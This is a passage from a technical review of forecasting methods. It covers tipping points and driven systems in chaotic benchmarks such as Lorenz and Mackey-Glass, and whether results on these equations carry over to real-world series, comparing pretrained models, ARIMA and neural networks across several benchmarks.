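*Tipping Point Forecasting in Non-Stationary Dynamics on Function Spaces* (2023) used the same drifting Lorenz system and forecast the time of the change 64 seconds ahead, to within 1 second. The method needed approximate knowledge of the equations. *Extrapolating tipping points and simulating non-stationary dynamics of complex systems* (2023) used NVAR to simulate a chaotic food-chain model. The simulated series changed behaviour as expected when a parameter crossed into a range absent from the training data.

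These successes do not imply that tipping points are generally predictable. Durstewitz and colleagues note that the problem is intractable in its most general form, so a method has to rely on assumptions, such as a smooth dependence on the parameter. Noise can also tip a system whose constants are fixed, by pushing it from one attractor to another. The Lorenz system can be used to test forecasts of such jumps when ρ is slightly below 24.74, where chaotic motion and two stable steady states coexist. Because process noise determines when the jump occurs, the forecast should give the probability of a jump rather than an exact time.

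Mackey-Glass is well suited to testing forecasters on drift across a tipping point. A researcher could slowly raise the delay τ from 12, where the cell count oscillates regularly, to 17, where it is chaotic, and end the training data before chaos begins. This test would also fit the equation's original purpose, which was to model disease.

Papers that test forecasters on a drifting system should report how fast the parameter drifts, how far it moves beyond its training range, and whether the forecaster receives its value. They should score the timing of the change separately from the behaviour afterwards. Long-term statistics need special care because a drifting system never settles into one distribution of states. Patel and Ott use the distribution of states at a single moment across many runs that started in the distant past.

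### Systems driven from outside

In a driven system, an outside influence, called the driver, changes the motion, and its future values may be known. Hemmer, Plaswig and Durstewitz (2026), in *Zero-Shot Long-Term Forecasting in Foundation Models for Non-Autonomous Dynamical Systems*, tested whether pretrained models can use those known values. They treated the driver as an extra variable of the system. After each free-running step, they replaced the model's prediction of the driver with its true value and left the other variables alone. DynaBase, which follows the most similar past state, is then more likely to select a moment when the driver had a similar value.

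One study compared DynaMix and DynaBase with Chronos-2 and TimesFM-3, two general forecasting models that also accept known future values of external inputs. One test system was a Duffing oscillator, which a switching force pushes towards one of two resting points. When the force was held constant, DynaBase reproduced the oscillations on the way to the correct resting point. TimesFM-3's forecast also moved towards the correct point but missed the oscillations.

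The other was a Rössler system in which one parameter moved back and forth between 3 and 6, switching the motion between regular and chaotic. DynaBase reproduced both kinds of motion, but TimesFM-3 did not. The parameter completed a cycle about every 670 steps, and the models received about 1,000 steps of context, so the context covered its whole range. The models therefore had to recognise which behaviour belonged to which value, but did not have to predict unfamiliar behaviour. Hemmer and colleagues expect worse results when the parameter leaves the range in the context.

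Giving DynaBase the driver also had mixed results on the Rössler system. It reduced the divergence from the true distribution of states from 6.1 to 4.1, but barely changed the average point error relative to the typical change per step (4.7 without the driver and 4.4 with it) and slightly worsened the match to the power spectrum. Each figure is an average over only three stretches of data.

A driven Lorenz benchmark could add a known force to one equation or vary ρ on a published schedule. It should include three versions, in which the forecaster receives the past and future values of this driver, only its past values, or neither. The differences between the scores show how much the forecaster gains from knowing the driver. Supplying future values is fair for a timetable or the hour of the day, but not for a driver such as the weather, which would itself need a forecast. Holding back part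 of the driver's range from training would also test extrapolation.

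## Whether success on these equations predicts success on real data

Simulated noise and drift make the Lorenz and Mackey-Glass series harder to forecast, but a simulation contains only the complications that someone put into it. Measured series have others, so researchers have to test directly whether results on the simulated series carry over to real data.

Chaotic systems could help with forecasting real data in three ways. Methods that perform best on chaotic series might also perform best on real ones, training on simulated chaos might improve forecasts of real series, and a method's failure on simple chaos might reveal a fault that matters elsewhere. These claims are independent, and the evidence for them differs a good deal.

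### Whether the same methods win

Exponential smoothing is the best-known counterexample. It was one of the weaker methods in Gilpin's 2023 comparison on chaotic systems, but it has done well in the M competitions, public forecasting contests that rely heavily on business and economic series.

*Statistical and Machine Learning forecasting methods* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2018) compared eight statistical and ten machine-learning methods on 1,045 monthly series from the third of these contests, M3. The six most accurate methods one step ahead were all statistical. Over 18 months, the most accurate were ARIMA, the Theta method, and a plain average of three kinds of exponential smoothing. Persistence with a seasonal adjustment beat half of the machine-learning methods. The LSTM, which later did very well on Gilpin's chaotic systems, was less accurate than an ordinary feedforward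 network.

This result is dated. The LSTM had only six units and took three past values as input, and each network trained on a single series of 63 to 108 months. But the result still shows how much the ranking can depend on the data.

Gilpin's explanation is that chaotic series are smooth and stationary (their statistical properties stay the same over time), whereas competition series are short and contain trends and calendar effects. Exponential smoothing estimates a level, a slope and a seasonal pattern. Eight years of monthly sales include each calendar month only eight times, so little else can be estimated reliably. These three estimates are of little use on the Lorenz system, because the level does not show where the system is on its attractor, extrapolating the slope soon takes the forecast off the attractor, and the circuits vary in length, so there is no fixed season.

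The most useful source on how forecasting methods perform as of 2026 is GIFT-Eval, a public benchmark with 97 forecasting tasks. *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (Chen and Wang, 2026) computes scores from the results available in July. Each method's loss on a task is divided by the loss of a seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the last cycle, and the score is the geometric mean of these ratios over all tasks. The naive forecast scores 1, and lower is better.

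| Method | Gilpin's chaotic systems, 2023 | M3 monthly series, 2018 | GIFT-Eval, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential smoothing | among the weaker methods | among the best | not listed |
| ARIMA | good for a classical method | among the best | 0.912 |
| LSTM | among the best | behind a feedforward network | not listed |
| N-BEATS | among the best | not tested | 0.816 |
| Chronos-2 (pretrained) | not tested | not tested | 0.485 |

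N-BEATS beats ARIMA on chaotic systems and on GIFT-Eval, so part of the ranking is the same on both. The other two pretrained models that Chen and Wang list, TimesFM-2.5 and Moirai-2.0, score 0.490 and 0.516.

Some of the gap between the pretrained models and the rest may come from the scoring. The loss is computed over nine quantiles of the forecast, from the 10th percentile to the 90th. If a method gives only one value, the benchmark uses it for all nine. When errors are normally distributed, replacing a single central value with the correct quantiles cuts the loss by about 23% without improving the central forecast. If N-BEATS entered with single values, good quantiles might have improved its score to about 0.63, still well behind the pretrained models. ARIMA's score may also understate its accuracy, because the organisers substituted the seasonal naive result whenever a statistical method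 ran out of time.

Copying past values also does better against pretrained models on chaotic systems than on GIFT-Eval. On chaotic systems, context parroting beat earlier versions of all three pretrained models. On GIFT-Eval, the pretrained models have roughly half the loss of the seasonal naive forecast, a cruder copying rule. This comparison is only suggestive because the measures and model versions differ. A plausible reason for the difference is that the pretrained models have learned how trends and calendar patterns usually continue, which doesn't help them forecast motion on an attractor.

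### Identical methods on both kinds of data

All of these comparisons involve different versions of each method, tuned by different people. Running identical methods on chaotic and real series would be better, but few studies have done so. *PSO-MISMO Modeling Strategy for Multi-Step-Ahead Time Series Prediction* (Bao, Xiong and Hu, 2013) is an early example. It used one type of neural network to compare six ways of forecasting 18 steps ahead, including free-running forecasts, separate direct forecasts for each step, and networks that output several steps at once. The data were 20 series from the logistic map, 20 from Mackey-Glass and 111 monthly business series from the NN3 competition.

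Bao and colleagues report the same ranking for all three data sets, with multi-step outputs first and free-running forecasts last, but problems with the chaotic results weaken this as evidence that rankings carry over to real data. Twelve of the 20 Mackey-Glass series have a delay of 15 or 16, which is too short for chaos, since Farmer found that it begins only above 16.8. On the logistic map, the networks' one-step error was about 0.7 times the average change from one value to the next. Forecasting 0.5 every time would score about 0.77 on the same measure, so the networks had barely learned the map, which Lapedes and Farber had learned almost exactly in 1987. A free-running forecast needs an accurate one-step rule, so it was likely to do badly here whatever the data. The study therefore gives little information about how competent forecasters would rank.

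Two recent studies together allow a comparison of three pretrained models, Panda, Chronos and DynaMix. Lai and colleagues tested them on about 9,300 chaotic systems. Durstewitz and colleagues tested them on eight real series: electricity transformer temperature, road traffic, cloud-service requests, soil temperature, air pressure, two kinds of brain recording (fMRI and EEG) and airline passenger numbers.

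For short-term forecasts on the real series, they used the mean absolute scaled error (MASE), which divides the forecast's average absolute error by that of a naive rule on the training data. In the usual definition, the naive rule forecasts only one step or one season ahead, so scores above 1 are normal at longer horizons. The table gives the geometric mean of the eight MASE scores and the median of the eight divergences from the true distribution of states, and lower is better throughout.

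| Model | Chaos: sMAPE over 128 steps | Real series: MASE | Chaos: divergence late in the forecast | Real series: divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 27.6 | 2.50 | 15.25 | 7.0 |
| Chronos | 36.0 | 2.33 | 7.37 | 6.0 |
| DynaMix | 47.1 | 2.21 | 3.50 | 0.4 |

The models' ranking by short-term accuracy reverses between the chaotic systems and the real series, with Panda going from the lowest error to the highest. Their ranking on long-term statistics stays the same.

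I don't put much weight on the exact reversal. Chronos falls behind DynaMix only because of one very poor result, on soil temperature, though Panda is last even without that result. Each group also found that its own model had the best short-term accuracy, so differences in set-up could explain much of the disagreement. The agreement on long-term statistics is more convincing, because Panda's own developers also found that it did badly on them.

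### Whether training on simulated chaos helps

Panda was trained only on simulated systems, but Lai and colleagues also ran it on three sets of laboratory measurements. The first contained the positions and momenta of a double pendulum. The second used microscope video to track the posture of *C. elegans* worms crawling on a gel. The third contained voltages from networks of 28 randomly connected electronic oscillators. These recordings have noise, gaps and changing conditions, none of which were in Panda's training data.

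Panda had lower errors than Chronos on all three. On the circuits, its lead grew as the oscillators became more strongly coupled, especially at long horizons. Chronos forecasts each variable separately while Panda combines them, so this is good evidence that combining variables helps when they influence each other.

The version of Chronos in this comparison had been retrained on the same chaotic systems, so the result is not evidence that training on chaos helps. A test of that would compare Chronos's forecasts of the same measurements before and after the retraining. Lai and colleagues also chose recordings known to come from an underlying dynamical process, which makes their sample of real data favourable. Panda's results on turbulent flow come from simulations, so they are not evidence about measured data.

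The eight series that Durstewitz and colleagues used are more varied. The table gives the MASE for the two models trained on simulated chaos, DynaMix and Panda, and for two general models, Chronos-2 and TiRex. It also includes AutoARIMA, which chooses and fits an ARIMA model for each series, and the best of three models trained on each series to reconstruct its dynamics.

| Series | DynaMix | Panda | Chronos-2 | TiRex | AutoARIMA | Best reconstruction model |
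|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer temperature | 1.61 | 2.86 | 1.71 | 1.46 | 1.46 | 1.09 |
| Road traffic | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 2.16 | 1.26 |
| Cloud requests | 2.62 | 2.38 | 1.66 | 1.44 | 1.90 | 2.88 |
| Soil temperature | 1.89 | 1.60 | 1.59 | 1.91 | 2.60 | 1.62 |
| Air pressure | 4.21 | 4.72 | 4.94 | 4.75 | 4.63 | 4.66 |
| fMRI | 2.03 | 5.12 | 2.61 | 2.53 | 2.59 | 4.20 |
| EEG | 3.00 | 2.38 | 2.76 | 2.46 | 2.37 | 1.95 |
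| Air passengers | 2.83 | 2.48 | 1.64 | 1.43 | 1.25 | 5.50 |

Among the study's pretrained models, including the original Chronos, a chaos-trained model had the lowest error on three of the eight series: DynaMix on air pressure and fMRI, and Panda on EEG. A general model had the lowest error on the other five. The general models were furthest ahead on road traffic, cloud requests and air passengers, all records of human activity. DynaMix's geometric mean of 2.21 is almost the same as AutoARIMA's 2.20, while TiRex's is lower, at 1.78.

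DynaMix still does well for its size and training. It has roughly 10,000 parameters, compared with tens of millions for TiRex, and it trained on only 34 simulated systems. The general models had trained on large collections of real series, including traffic, weather and electricity data, so several of these tests used kinds of data they had already seen.

Simulated chaos therefore seems to be a usable substitute for real training data, but it is still unclear whether it is better than real data or adds anything to it. Durstewitz and colleagues recommend that developers of general models train on simulated dynamical systems. Testing that advice would require training the same design twice, once on real series alone and once on an equally large mixture of real and chaotic series, and comparing the two on a benchmark such as GIFT-Eval.

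### What a failure on chaos reveals

Failure on a chaotic system is a poor reason to discard a method for short forecasts. A free-running linear model cannot be chaotic, so AutoARIMA is certain to fail a long test on the Lorenz system. Yet among the six methods that Durstewitz and colleagues trained on each series separately, it had the lowest short-term error on four of the eight real series: cloud requests, air pressure, fMRI and air passengers.

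Success on these equations is a better predictor of success on real data for long forecasts than for short ones. On Lorenz, Chronos falls into a repeating cycle. When Durstewitz and colleagues ran the pretrained models for 10,000 steps on the real series, every model except DynaMix ended in a constant value or a cycle. On soil temperature, the divergence from the true distribution was 0.06 for DynaMix, 3.00 for TiRex and 8.92 for Chronos. DynaMix had the lowest divergence on seven of the eight series, with road traffic the exception. Someone who wanted to simulate many years of plausible soil temperatures could have used a Lorenz test to rule out Chronos.

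Chaotic systems have also exposed a fault in how people train recurrent networks. Training requires calculating how a small change in the network's state at one step would affect its error many steps later. This calculation multiplies the stretching factors of all the steps in between, and the same product defines the Lyapunov exponent. If a network reproduces chaotic motion, the product must grow exponentially. With stretching of 5% per step, it reaches about 17,000 after 200 steps, and training becomes unstable.

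A method called generalised teacher forcing deals with this by moving the network's state part of the way towards the state implied by the data at every training step:

corrected state = (1 − α)·(network's state) + α·(state from the data)

This multiplies each stretching factor by 1 − α. In the example, an α of about 0.048 is enough to cancel the growth, since 0.952 × 1.05 is roughly 1. A larger α would make training more stable but give the network less training in running on its own.

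Durstewitz and colleagues applied the method to Mamba, a recent kind of recurrent network, on human EEG. The MASE over 20 steps fell from 14.2 to 10.1, and the divergence from the true distribution fell from 11.45 to 4.86. This is the most direct support for the idea that faults found on chaotic systems matter elsewhere, because the method came from chaos theory and worked on measured data. But it is only one demonstration, and the errors remained large. The improvement doesn't prove that the EEG is chaotic, since training on longer forecasts could help on many kinds of series.

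### The case that dynamical systems theory has little to offer

Durstewitz and colleagues want forecasters to adopt ideas from dynamical systems theory, but they also set out the opposing view. Most of the theory concerns systems with at most three variables, all of them measured, with no noise and fixed rules. Most series that people need to forecast come from very noisy systems that have many variables, only a few of them measured, and are subject to outside influences and changing conditions. Knowing about an upcoming event may matter more than the whole history of the series. On this view, effort would be better spent on statistics, external data and perhaps language models that contain some knowledge of the world.

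They reply that theory exists for systems with noise and outside influences, although it is less developed, and that a disturbance can often be treated as a push that moves the state around a fixed landscape. This works when the pushes are small compared with the system's own motion. In daily shop sales, a promotion or a public holiday can account for most of the change, so the landscape explains little of it. They also acknowledge that models with explicit noise usually reconstruct dynamics less well than deterministic ones, even when the true system is noisy.

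They argue that high dimension and hidden variables mostly make a trained model harder to analyze. In their view, the training methods are "largely indifferent" to dimension and noise, and delay embedding can stand in for missing variables. That is right about the algorithms, but higher-dimensional systems also require more data. Ten times as much data brings the nearest similar past state about three times closer on the Lorenz attractor, but only 11% closer on an attractor with a dimension of 20. A model that learns a smooth rule needs less data than one that looks up similar states, but every method needs more as the dimension rises.

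Their results only partly support their claim that reconstruction models also match most others on short-term forecasts. The best of their three reconstruction models beat AutoARIMA on four series and lost on four, and choosing the best of three after the fact favors them. Some of the losses were large, with an error more than four times AutoARIMA's on air passengers and, on cloud requests, a score of 23.12 for the reservoir computer against AutoARIMA's 1.90.

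The fMRI result is also a problem for them. They cite earlier work in which models fitted to these recordings had a positive Lyapunov exponent, which suggests chaos. But AutoARIMA beat all three reconstruction models on the recordings, scoring 2.59 against 4.20 for the best of the three (lower is better). A method designed for chaos need not give the best short-term forecast, even when a real series may be chaotic.

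They add that the two approaches can be combined. For instance, a language model could give a reconstruction model information about outside events. That seems sensible, but they report no test of it. The objection is persuasive for short-term forecasts of human activity, but much less so for long-term statistics, where DynaMix has a large lead across very different kinds of data.

### The faults of standard real-world benchmarks

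The usual collections of real data also have serious faults, so it would be unfair to judge the chaotic benchmarks against an ideal collection. *Seeking SOTA* (Saqur, Bergmeir and colleagues, 2026) examined nine data sets that became standard for long-horizon forecasting after 2021. Four contain measurements from electricity transformers, and the others cover road traffic, electricity use, weather, exchange rates and influenza-like illness. Most of them have strong daily, weekly or yearly cycles that continue unchanged from the training data into the test data, so a method can forecast them largely by learning the cycles.

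They therefore ran a plain linear autoregression, a technique they date to 1951. On hourly data from one electrical transformer, its mean squared error was 0.358 at 96 hours and 0.424 at 720 hours. TimeMixer++, a deep network from 2025, had errors of 0.361 and 0.467. Informer, the 2021 transformer model that helped to establish these data sets, had errors of 0.865 and 1.181. The autoregression was close to the best methods on all four electrical transformer data sets, though it was not always the best.

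Published scores on these data are also hard to reproduce. When a simple linear model called DLinear was used to forecast 720 hours ahead on data from a second electricity transformer, the original paper reported an error of 0.605, but two later attempts to repeat the result gave 0.743 and 0.839. Many papers claim progress based on much smaller differences. *There are no Champions in Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* (2025) reports that, across more than 3,500 networks trained on 14 data sets, slight changes to the set-up or the error measure were enough to undermine the belief that newly published models improve on older ones.

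Saqur and colleagues also criticise papers that forecast the standard weather data 30 days or more ahead, because specialised weather models are reliable for only 10 to 12 days. A researcher used to thinking in Lyapunov times would probably have questioned whether such a forecast could predict more than the seasonal average.

Chaotic series avoid some of these faults. They have no fixed cycle to learn, and a researcher who doubts a ranking can generate a hundred new test stretches, whereas everyone who uses the hourly transformer data shares the same 17,420 time steps. But the standard Lorenz and Mackey-Glass series don't have the abrupt breaks, changing volatility and drifting relationships that Saqur and colleagues say are missing, so a benchmark that replaced the transformer data with Lorenz would still be narrow.

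An average over many real data sets has a different weakness. Saqur and colleagues point out that a model can have the best average by being fairly good at everything, while a specialist remains better on any particular series. Similarly, Chronos-2's score of 0.485 over 97 GIFT-Eval tasks makes it a sensible first choice for an unfamiliar series, but doesn't guarantee that it will beat a well-chosen model of one power station.

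### Which real series resemble the equations

Results on the two equations are most relevant to physical devices with few important variables, little noise and steady operating conditions, such as electronic oscillators, the double pendulum and lasers like the one in the Santa Fe competition. Recordings of these devices can be long and finely sampled, and the same dynamics apply throughout.

Mackey-Glass began as a model of blood-cell production, and other physiological signals, such as worm posture, heartbeats and brain activity, also have internal dynamics that a forecaster might learn. But the body also responds to its surroundings, and measurements of it are noisy. Durstewitz and colleagues smoothed their EEG data over 15 samples before using it, which removes noise that a forecaster in a clinic would face. If the smoothing window was centred on each sample, it also let a few future values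 into the inputs.

Electricity demand and road traffic resemble the Mackey-Glass and Lorenz systems less, because the clock, the calendar and the weather drive much of their movement. Retail sales resemble them even less, because a typical record is short, promotions and holidays interrupt it, and slow-selling products have many zeros. Durstewitz and colleagues accept that counts and categories are harder for their methods, particularly in short series. Airline passenger numbers are the closest of their eight series to this type, and all three of their reconstruction models did badly on them.

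A statistical test can help with a series somewhere in the middle. The researcher makes 19 artificial copies with the same power spectrum as the original but with randomised phases. This keeps everything that a linear model could use and destroys any nonlinear rule. The researcher then runs the same nonlinear forecaster on the original and on every copy. If the original has the lowest error of the 20, which would happen by chance 5% of the time, the series probably contains some nonlinear structure. If it does not, the forecaster has found nothing that a linear model would miss, and its score on Lorenz is no reason to prefer it. The test can mislead when the series has a trend or a sudden break, because the copies have neither, so the researcher should remove these first.
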